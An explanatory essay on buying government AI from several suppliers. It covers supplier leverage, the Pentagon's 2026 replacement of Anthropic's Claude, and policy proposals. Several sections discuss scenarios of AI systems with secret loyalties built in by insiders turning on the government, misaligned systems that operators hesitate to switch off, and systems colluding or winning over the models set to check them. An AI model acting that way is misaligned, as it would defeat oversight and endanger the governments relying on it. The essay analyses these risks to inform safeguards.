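# Buying AI from several suppliers so that no system becomes indispensable

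## What makes an AI system indispensable

Governments buy most of their advanced AI from private companies, and only a handful of companies make the most capable systems. Multi-vendor sourcing means keeping two or more suppliers at work on the same job. With exactly two, it is usually called dual-sourcing. Armed forces have long bought missiles and engines this way, largely in the hope of lower prices. A further reason to do so with AI is that a government may come to rely on one system so heavily that it cannot do without it. A supplier or an AI system is indispensable when its withdrawal would harm the buyer so much that the buyer accepts its terms instead.

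### Who supplies a government's AI

A model reaches a soldier or an official through several companies. A developer trains it, as Anthropic does with Claude, OpenAI with the GPT models and Google with Gemini. These are frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services or Oracle, operates the data centres that run the model. An integrator builds the model into the software people use. Each of these companies is a supplier, and some play more than one role. Google, for instance, trains models and rents out computing.

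The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for finding and striking targets, has all these layers. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the integrator is Palantir, a data-analytics company. Its platform combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one map, and part of it passes users' questions to a language model. Palantir's commercial customers choose that model from a catalogue. Military users had far less choice, because Maven runs on classified networks and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models there. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir also owns the Maven platform, although taxpayers funded its development. The Pentagon could therefore replace Anthropic's Claude with another model and still depend on Palantir just as much.

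So it matters which layer a new supplier belongs to. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) lists eight companies the Pentagon had just made agreements with. The list includes OpenAI and Google, but also Oracle, which mainly rents out computing, and Nvidia, best known for its chips, so the agreements don't give the Pentagon eight replacements for a model.

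Single-source buying means relying on one supplier for a given job, by choice or because there is no other. It can begin for good reasons, such as when one product is plainly the best or only one has clearance for secret work. A second source is a supplier that a buyer adds alongside an existing one. Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Establishing or maintaining alternative sources* (2026), an agency may exclude a supplier from a contract in order to build up an alternative, if the agency's head or a delegate signs a written justification.

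Without such a push, single-source buying tends to lead to lock-in, where the buyer stays with a worse offer because changing supplier is too expensive or too much work. With AI models, much of the difficulty is repeating work already done for the old model. Staff must learn how to phrase instructions for the new one, programmers must connect other software to it and test the results, and security officials must clear it for secret networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave this as the reason he could not simply turn on a few other models when he wanted them. The department has since named preventing "AI vendor lock" as a purpose of its new agreements, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

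### The two parts of leverage

Leverage is what a supplier or system can extract because the buyer would be worse off without it. The size of the buyer's loss depends on the quality gap and the switching time. The quality gap is how much worse the next best system does the job. The switching time is how long it takes, after losing a supplier, until another does its work adequately.

Suppose an AI system is worth $10 million a day to a ministry, compared with having no such system. The best replacement is 80% as good, and switching to it takes 200 days. If the supplier withdraws the system, the ministry has nothing for 200 days and loses $2 billion. If the same replacement is ready at once, the ministry loses only $2 million a day, or $400 million over the same period. Having the replacement ready therefore reduces the loss by four-fifths, even though the replacement itself is no better.

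The general formula is short. Let *v* be the system's daily value, *q* the quality of the replacement as a share of the original, *T* the switching time in days, and *H* the number of days over which the buyer counts its losses, with *H* at least as long as *T*. The buyer loses everything during the switch and the quality gap afterwards:

*Loss = vT + (1 − q)v(H − T) = (1 − q)vH + qvT*

The right-hand side separates the two parts. The term *(1 − q)vH* is the price of the quality gap, which the buyer pays for as long as it goes without the better system. The term *qvT* is the price of delay, which it pays once. In the example they come to $400 million and $1.6 billion. Other values give a feel for how they interact:

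| Quality of the replacement | Switching time | Loss over 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 days | $2 billion |
| 95% | 200 days | $2 billion |
| 80% | 30 days | $640 million |
| 80% | none | $400 million |
| 95% | none | $100 million |
| 40% | none | $1.2 billion |

If a nearly perfect rival system takes 200 days to install, the ministry bears the full loss until it is ready. A poor rival would prevent less than half of the loss even if it were ready immediately.

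With the original figures, the loss from the quality gap would take 800 days to equal the loss from the delay. A lead in AI may well not last that long. Rand Waldron, who runs Oracle's government cloud business, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW, in remarks carried by Washington Technology, that defence officials hesitate to commit to one model because they may need a different one six months later. If that is right, delay is usually the larger part of leverage. It is also the part a buyer can do most about, since a ministry cannot improve a rival's model but can connect, test and clear it in advance.

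Real cases are more complicated than the arithmetic, partly because the daily value is not constant. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. A supplier that threatened to leave just before such a day would have more leverage than one would estimate from a yearly average. Quality also varies by job. Michael has credited Claude with strength in coding and Gemini with advantages in robotics, so the same rival may be an adequate replacement in one office and a bad one in another.

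The daily value can also rise gradually without the system improving, because the old way of working disappears. An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match one from the Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. An army that has sent those 2,000 people elsewhere cannot reassemble them in a week, so losing the software then harms it far more than it would have in the year it first bought the licence.

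The buyer's potential loss sets only an upper limit on what a supplier can extract, because a supplier that leaves also gives up income. The economist Barry Eichengreen has recalled Albert Hirschman's argument, in a 1945 book on trade and national power, that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. The same comparison of losses applies to a company and a ministry. If the company earns $200 million a year from a contract whose loss would cost the ministry $2 billion, the company's threat to leave is easy to believe.

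The Pentagon faced both parts of leverage at once in 2026. Dawn, citing Reuters interviews, reported that Pentagon staff and contractors had six months to stop using Anthropic's tools but were reluctant to because they thought the alternatives were worse. By October, Palantir's technology chief was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced the tools with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Toh and Mullins, writing two weeks later, still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

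### A company's leverage and a system's own

People worry about dependence for two different reasons. The more familiar one is that a company may use its position to set terms, such as a higher price or a ban on some uses of its product. The terms need not be bad. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, limits that many citizens might want. Michael objected because he did not think one private company should decide the military's rules. Still, a company consists of people, and a government can bargain with them, regulate them or take them to court.

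The other worry is that operators may come to depend on an AI system too much to switch it off. This can happen without any threat, and even when the developer is the one asking for the shutdown. For example, the operators may leave the system on because they would lose $2 billion by switching it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep the full legal and physical power to stop an AI and yet have no workable alternative to it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, using a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. The people in charge may see that an AI ought to go offline and still be unwilling to act, because they depend on it economically, operationally, politically or psychologically.

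This reluctance does little harm as long as the system does what it should. It matters most if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Operators will probably suspect misalignment without being able to prove it. Suppose that a misaligned system would do $10 billion of damage if it kept running. Operators who weigh only the money will switch it off once the probability of misalignment, multiplied by $10 billion, exceeds the cost of doing without it. If that cost is $2 billion, they will wait until the probability is above 20%. If a replacement is ready and the cost is only $400 million, they will act once it is above 4%. Real operators can't estimate such harms this precisely and won't reason this neatly, but a cheaper shutdown makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

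A ministry can become less dependent on a supplier without becoming less dependent on a model, and vice versa. If two cloud companies sell the same model, a ministry that buys it from both weakens each company's leverage but depends on the model as much as before. A ministry that buys two models from one developer can switch either of them off more easily, but the developer can still withdraw both.

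The second worry reflects a broader argument about dependence on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern states serve their citizens reasonably well partly because of elections, but also because they need people as taxpayers, as officials who apply the law with some discretion, and as soldiers who can refuse an order. A state that needs its people less tends to listen to them less, and the paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. AI that does the work of officials and soldiers would also make a state need its people less. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because a state that insists on human staff may fall behind one that does not.

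This argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and no state yet runs mainly on AI, so nobody can say how strong the effect would be. But it does explain why dependence is hard to undo, since each step looks like a gain in efficiency and removes some of the people who could have taken the work back. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that the most visible downsides of restraining AI development grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, and rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. Buying from several suppliers does not address this broader dependence on AI. A ministry with five interchangeable AI systems can drop any one of them, but it has no more need for its human staff than a ministry with one system.

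### What a rival changes

A supplier's threat to leave has force only if the buyer would be much worse off afterwards, which is not the case when another supplier can take over the work. The supplier that left would also lose its income to a competitor. The competitor is in the same position, so neither can dictate terms. If the worry is the AI system itself, the operators can switch it off without serious disruption because another system can take over. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) recommends that governments buy military AI from multiple providers, mainly to guard against people who might use AI to seize power.

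For any of this to work, the rival has to be good enough, ready and independent. Quality and readiness are the *q* and *T* of the formula. The formula leaves out independence because it assumes that whatever removes the first system leaves the second one running, which may be false. Two models may run in the same data centre, so that a single failure there (a common cause) disables both. They may have correlated errors, making mistakes on the same questions more often than chance would predict, and two misaligned systems might even act together against their buyer. In the ministry's case, if there is an even chance that the event which removes the first system also removes its ready replacement, leaving the ministry with nothing for 200 days, the expected loss rises from $400 million to $1.2 billion. That is the same expected loss as if the replacement had been only 40% as good as the first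 system.

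## Deciding what a second supplier is for

A ministry that wants cheaper AI needs a different arrangement from one that fears a coup, even if both call it multi-vendor sourcing. People recommend using several suppliers to guard against four harms: high prices and one-sided terms, the sudden loss of a supplier, a seizure of power through subverted military AI, and a misaligned system that nobody catches. An arrangement that deals well with one harm may do nothing about another, or may even make it worse.

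### Better prices and terms

The main legislative proposal in the United States is about competition. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* in May 2025. It covers cloud computing, data infrastructure and foundation models, which it defines broadly enough to include every frontier model. The Secretary of Defense would have to hold a competition for each purchase and keep exclusive rights to government data. The competition would have to give priority to "multi-cloud technology", which lets data and programs move between cloud companies, unless that was infeasible or a danger to national security. Large contractors would need permission to train their commercial products on the department's data. This rule would also limit suppliers' leverage, because a supplier that trains on military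 data can get better at military work in a way its rivals cannot match.

According to a summary from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), the department had already awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and the sponsors wanted it to avoid terms that would make switching difficult or expensive later. They expected consolidation to raise prices, reduce innovation and concentrate risk.

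The bill sets no minimum number of suppliers. One company could win every competition, and the losers would be neither required nor paid to stay ready to take over. The preference for multi-cloud technology concerns where software runs, not which model it uses, so the department could satisfy it by running a single developer's model on two clouds. These rules may be enough to get better prices, since a rival only has to be a credible contender for the next contract. But they give little protection if the current supplier leaves halfway through its contract.

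The bill has advanced slowly. Its first version, from December 2024, never left committee, according to MeriTalk's *DOD AI Cloud Competition Bill Getting New Life in Senate*. The second had House sponsors from both parties. Parts of it then entered the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets policy for the US military. According to the *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the department would have to buy AI and cloud services competitively, give priority to "multi-vendor technology" and promote interoperability, so that different companies' products work together. It would also have to brief Congress on how to move to several clouds without depending on any one vendor.

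"Multi-vendor" is broader than "multi-cloud", but the provision makes it a priority without setting a quota. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the two chambers' bills in July and listed no House counterpart to the provision, so it would have to survive negotiations between them. The comparison also includes a stricter rule in the Senate's bill, which requires second sources for the solid rocket motors of certain munitions. The bill's requirements for AI are limited to a competition and no lock-in.

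Holding a competition for one contract doesn't guarantee that there will be bidders for the next. Toh and Mullins recall that from the late 1970s the US government outsourced more and more of its weapons development, expecting commercial competition to deliver faster and cheaper innovation. When defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the industry consolidated into a handful of firms, and costs did not fall. A buyer who wants lower prices therefore has to care whether the losing bidders survive.

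### Continuity

Google was the Pentagon's main industry partner on Project Maven, which produced the Maven Smart System, until it withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins recount that Palantir soon took over the contract. The programme was only about a year old, so the military probably lost little when Google left. A supplier's withdrawal from a system in daily use would be far more serious.

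For this purpose one replacement is enough, provided that staff have already connected, tested and cleared it. It also helps if the replacement resembles the original. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two plants to be able to make each critical chip. Both plants could make the same part, so engineers did not have to redesign the equipment if one plant was lost. Two developers' models are never identical in this way. They respond differently to the same instructions, and a ministry has to discover those differences before an emergency.

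The replacement also has to be safe from whatever made the original unavailable. Most frontier models run on Nvidia's chips, and prue points out that a flaw in the chips' built-in software, a faulty driver or a break in supply could disable several companies' models at once. The proposed remedy is to require some government systems to run on other makers' chips. Suppliers can also share a motive for withdrawing. If employees at two companies object to the same military use, both companies may withdraw in the same month, however separate their data centres are.

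US policy has lately moved towards adopting AI faster. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". If that works, it will shorten the switching time.

Required testing may not cover a standby model, however. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027 and to apply it to all major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues explain that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A standby model with fewer users would be exempt, even though the department would have to trust it at short notice.

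### Preventing a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives a different reason for using several suppliers, which is the risk of secret loyalties. These are hidden aims that someone builds into an AI system so that it serves that person while appearing to serve its owner. Plotters in an ordinary coup must win over soldiers, any of whom might refuse or report them. With AI, a few people with enough access to the training process might not need anyone else.

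In one of their scenarios, the head of an AI company replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the same loyalty into later ones. Eventually the armed forces buy robots or drones with this hidden loyalty. The machines pass the security tests and turn on the government once they are in service.

The report proposes a "balance of production", in which several providers supply autonomous military systems, so that if one provider had subverted its systems, they would not be enough for a coup. The report adds that this is insufficient, because if all the providers use AI from a single project, that project could subvert everything they make. Several AI projects must therefore supply both the AI that pilots the weapons and the AI that designs them.

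The design stage is easy to overlook. Engineers at four rival drone makers might all write their control software with the same coding model. Even if that model is perfectly loyal, according to the report, weapons that one project's AI designed in a hurry may share software, so an attacker who found a few flaws could take over most of them.

The number of suppliers this requires depends on how much of the force a coup would take. Suppose that plotters need 30% of a country's autonomous weapons, that suppliers have equal shares, and that each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being disloyal. With two or three suppliers, each one's share is above 30%, so a single disloyal supplier is enough. With four, each has 25%, and it takes two:

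| Equal suppliers | Share of each | Disloyal suppliers needed | Chance that plotters control 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 33% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 2 | 1.4% |

On these invented figures, adding a second supplier nearly doubles the danger, and it takes four suppliers to bring the danger below that of having one. The calculation overstates the danger of having two suppliers because it ignores resistance. If half of the weapons rebelled, the other half could fight back, whereas if a sole supplier were disloyal, the buyer would have nothing to fight with. But the threshold could be lower than 30%. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If 10% of the weapons were enough, the buyer would need eleven equal suppliers to keep each one's share below that level,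 and only a handful of companies train frontier models.

Each AI developer's share of the force is the one that matters. If five drone makers each supply a fifth of the force and four of them use the same developer's model, that developer could subvert 80% of the force.

As a further safeguard against secret loyalties, the authors suggest giving the weapons a remote off-switch that humans control and that works independently of the AI's training. Dividing production among suppliers does little against a head of state who makes every supplier's weapons obey them personally. For that danger, the authors suggest that no one person should command enough autonomous weapons for a coup. They call their rules preliminary and say that the danger depends on AI much more capable than that of April 2025, when they published the report. Their case rests on scenarios and on the history of coups by humans,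 so it supports the general idea of dividing production better than it supports any particular number of suppliers.

### Checking one system against another

A second supplier's AI can also monitor the first's. Forethought argues that if several projects have similar capabilities, their systems could monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which would limit the harm from one project's secretly loyal systems. The same arrangement might also catch a misaligned system. The capabilities need to be similar because a much weaker system may not understand what the stronger one is doing. If one developer pulls far ahead, a government can still buy from its rivals, but their models will be poor at monitoring the leader's.

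prue proposes something similar for government advice under the name "ensemble governance". Several different models would analyse the same question, and officials would compare the answers before deciding. Unlike a standby, a checking model has to be at work every day on the same material as the model it checks. Two models are enough to reveal a disagreement. They can't show which of them is wrong, so the buyer also needs a third opinion or, better, a person with the time and authority to investigate.

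Checking one model against another works only if they make different mistakes. prue imagines several governments' AI systems mistaking minor military drills for preparation for war. The systems all advise aggressive countermeasures, and officials are too used to good advice to question it. prue concedes that the scenario is somewhat absurd, but the weakness it illustrates is real. When two models share an error, their agreement makes people more confident in it, so using a second model with the same flaws can be worse than having no check at all.

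The post attributes this risk to shared designs and overlapping training data, but its real examples are failures at single companies. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, and xAI's Grok inserted political comments into unrelated answers. Another company's model might well have detected either failure, so these cases are better evidence for comparing models than for the fear that all models will fail together. A misaligned system might also try to win over its checker, even one with similar capabilities.

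### The case for a single supplier

Every additional supplier is another company to secure and inspect. If each has an independent 5% chance of letting a spy into the ministry's secret data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 5% with one supplier and about 19% with four. A fourth supplier reduced the danger in the coup example because the plotters needed two suppliers, but it increases this risk because a spy needs only one. A ministry can limit the damage by giving each supplier only part of its data, but then no supplier is ready to take over all the work, and none can check another's work on data it has never seen.

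Inspecting suppliers takes effort too. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would have the Pentagon vet its large AI contractors continuously. The companies would report any "concerning" behaviour by their models, such as unprompted autonomous actions, and who has access to the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model and would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Pentagon staff would have to read and test all of this for each company.

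The bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, among other conditions. A department that divided $300 million of work equally among four companies could leave all of them below the threshold, if they had no other contracts. Splitting the work to reduce dependence would then weaken the oversight that the bill is meant to improve, unless Congress based the threshold on how sensitive the work was.

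The stronger argument against using several suppliers is the case for a single national project that would combine a country's frontier AI development. Forethought opposes such a project on balance, but concedes that developers would no longer race each other, that the project could invest more in safety, and that better security would make it harder for foreign spies, or the AI systems themselves, to copy the models out. A ministry that merely buys from one company would become dependent on it without getting most of these advantages, because the other developers would keep racing for other customers and spies could still steal from them.

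The report's main objection to a national project is that outsiders could not check it. The project's staff would know far more than anyone else about how to hide or find a loyalty in an AI system, and the AI systems they used as auditors might share that loyalty. No rival system of similar ability could monitor the project's own. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems, and the whole government would depend on them. The report therefore advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

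Someone who thinks theft or reckless racing is the most likely cause of disaster could accept the whole argument and still prefer a single project, and nobody has reliable estimates of either danger. But the objection does show that a single project is easier to inspect only if someone outside it is competent to inspect it.

If a government centralises anyway, Forethought recommends letting several organisations sell access to the project's systems. This could improve prices and service, but it wouldn't make production more balanced, since every seller would offer the same AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends drafting a plan for such a project in advance, because a government will probably design it during a crisis and use whatever template exists. The plan could include outside audits, expiry dates and guarantees of access that keep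 any one company from controlling all the layers.

Toh and Mullins would rather reduce the dependence on industry as a whole. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, above all the systems that hold its data, and to accept the initial expense and inefficiency. They would still buy commercial technology where it helps. A government could follow their proposal with one supplier or several. Each of the four purposes requires some in-house expertise, because a ministry without its own experts can't judge a bid, run a test or decide what to do when two models give different answers.

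### What each purpose requires

The same two companies can serve more than one purpose, but they won't always do so. A ministry that wants continuity needs a replacement that behaves as much like the original as possible, while checking requires a model that makes different mistakes. A model chosen for its similarity may therefore not be good at catching the original's mistakes. In the table, the number of suppliers needed to prevent a seizure of power comes from the 30% example.

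| Purpose | Suppliers needed | Independence needed | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prices and terms | Two credible bidders at each award, even if only one wins | Separate owners who do not coordinate their bids | Offers improve when a rival bids, and the current supplier sometimes loses |
| Continuity | One at work and one ready | No shared data centre, chip supply or reason to withdraw | In a surprise drill, the replacement does the work adequately within the agreed time |
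| Preventing a seizure of power | At least four with equal shares, and more if a smaller force could carry out a coup | Different developers for the AI that designs the weapons and the AI that pilots them | An outside audit finds no developer whose AI could subvert enough weapons for a coup |
| Checking a misaligned system | Two at work on the same material, plus a person or third system to settle disagreements | Similar capability, different mistakes and no cooperation between the systems | The checker catches faults that testers have hidden in the first system's work |

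## How the Pentagon replaced its main AI supplier

DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which develops the Grok models. But only Anthropic's Claude was running on the classified networks, so the other three contracts did not provide a replacement for secret work. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in February 2026, the department had to build alternatives, which took about seven months. The episode provides a rare measurement of how long it takes to switch suppliers. It also raises the main objection to buying from several suppliers, which is that a buyer with alternatives can drop a supplier over its safety limits.

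### Four contracts and one working model

Anthropic had spent years getting onto the classified networks. Most of the details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects. A rival that began the same process on the day of the break and took as long would have finished in August 2027.

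The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for classified work, but its main supplier for unclassified work was Google. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a portal meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only model on it at first, though officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow.

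### The break with Anthropic

The dispute began with the plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported a month later that the Pentagon was pressing all four developers to accept such terms.

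Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises in a contract. According to the District Court, the company could not see what military users asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. It also could not alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Its main leverage was that it could refuse the next contract or withhold the next model.

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other vendors, which would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon shut it out of sensitive systems. Officials had previously understood that label as a defence against sabotage by hostile outsiders. He might instead invoke the Defense Production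 Act, a law from the Korean War, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the country could not do without a system that the first had implied was dangerous.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed six months for those, like the Pentagon, that relied on them. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the talks failed.

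### Seven months to move the work

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. Some agencies acted before they knew what they would lose. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on March 2, while it was disabling Claude.

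The armed forces had built Claude into software they were using in the Iran war. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, citing CBS News, reports that officials used Claude after the ban to summarise documents and organise logistics. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

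A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine's article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the time at minutes. Getting security approvals and rebuilding the workflows that staff had designed around Claude took longer. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

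OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the classified networks within hours of the break. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, all for "lawful operational use". The eight were OpenAI, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had permission to operate on classified networks. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil on August 31, almost nine months after officials had said they would be added soon. By then OpenAI had been a willing supplier with a Pentagon contract for more than a year, so a signed contract is poor evidence that a supplier is ready.

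On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the work on Maven, the military's targeting software, had moved months earlier. By October 5 the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

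| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Hegseth order the phase-out | February 27 | 0 |
| Their six-month limit expires | August 27 | 181 |
| The chief information officer's 180-day limit expires | September 1 | 186 |
| Michael reports about 90% of classified work moved | September 10 | 195 |
| The BBC reports that use has ended | October 5 | 220 |

The department missed its deadlines by about a month at most, which is respectable for a bureaucracy that is slow to install even routine software. These figures are rough. Michael did not explain whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. The BBC's date is that of a news report, so the last use may have ended some days earlier. The legal dispute may also have slowed the work, since a judge had meanwhile ordered the White House to stop telling agencies to remove Anthropic's products.

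### How dependent the Pentagon was

The switching time was close to the 200 days in the example of the ministry, but the Pentagon still had Claude while it waited, whereas the ministry had no system. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover, and Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not cooperate. If the ministry's supplier had likewise kept working until the replacement was ready, the ministry would have paid for the move but avoided the $2 billion loss.

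A contract that requires a departing supplier to stay for a handover can therefore provide much of the protection of a standby system. It helps in a dispute over terms, where the old system still works and its developer is willing to honour the contract. It does not help if the developer goes bankrupt, a flaw disables the model, or operators suspect that the model is misaligned and want to switch it off at once.

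The Pentagon gave up Claude rather than accept Anthropic's terms, so Claude was not indispensable to it, at least with six months to replace it. Losing Claude abruptly in the first days of the Iran war would have been much harder to cope with. Officials apparently expected such a loss to be damaging, because they gave themselves six months to leave when the Treasury needed about a week, kept using Claude in combat operations, and considered forcing Anthropic to supply it.

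After the ban, the government still depended on Anthropic for cyber defence. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave government partners access to it. The District Court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using it around the same time. Michael called the model's arrival "a cyber moment". The government could find other models to summarise intelligence reports, but it apparently did not want to do without the best one for cyber defence, even from a company it had declared a security risk.

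### Whether the replacements are good enough

Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief also reported a smooth change, but *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) points out that he was speaking as a military contractor whose own platform had used Claude. Both men had reason to call the change a success. Michael was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with the Claude his users remembered, and a newer Claude might have improved as well.

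On the other side, Vincent quoted an official in September who pays for Claude at home and gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The difference is little evidence about the models, because the official's complaints were about GenAI.mil, which lacked a connection to other software, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). The Pentagon had boasted in May that users of the portal had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, so officials may mean different things by the word. Claude never ran on GenAI.mil, where it would have faced the same restrictions. The complaint is evidence that a buyer can waste much of a good model's value by connecting it badly.

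The stronger doubts come from Toh and Mullins and from the Pentagon staff who were reluctant to give up Claude. In a fair test, analysts would have graded the old and new models' answers to the same tasks without knowing which model wrote them. Neither Michael nor the department's critics have offered such results, so the quality gap remains unknown.

A new model can also be riskier at first, even if it is just as good. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much), told Scientific American that users who had learned to watch for Claude's mistakes might miss the different mistakes of its replacement. She later welcomed the agreements with eight companies as "long overdue", partly because people who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that none of them is always right.

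### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon choose its AI suppliers.

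The other case, brought under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. On September 25 a panel upheld the exclusion two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use.

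In December 2026 the Pentagon works without Claude and has a favourable appeals ruling, but the dispute isn't over. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on November 20. A victory would remove the label from Anthropic but would not require the Pentagon to buy from the company again.

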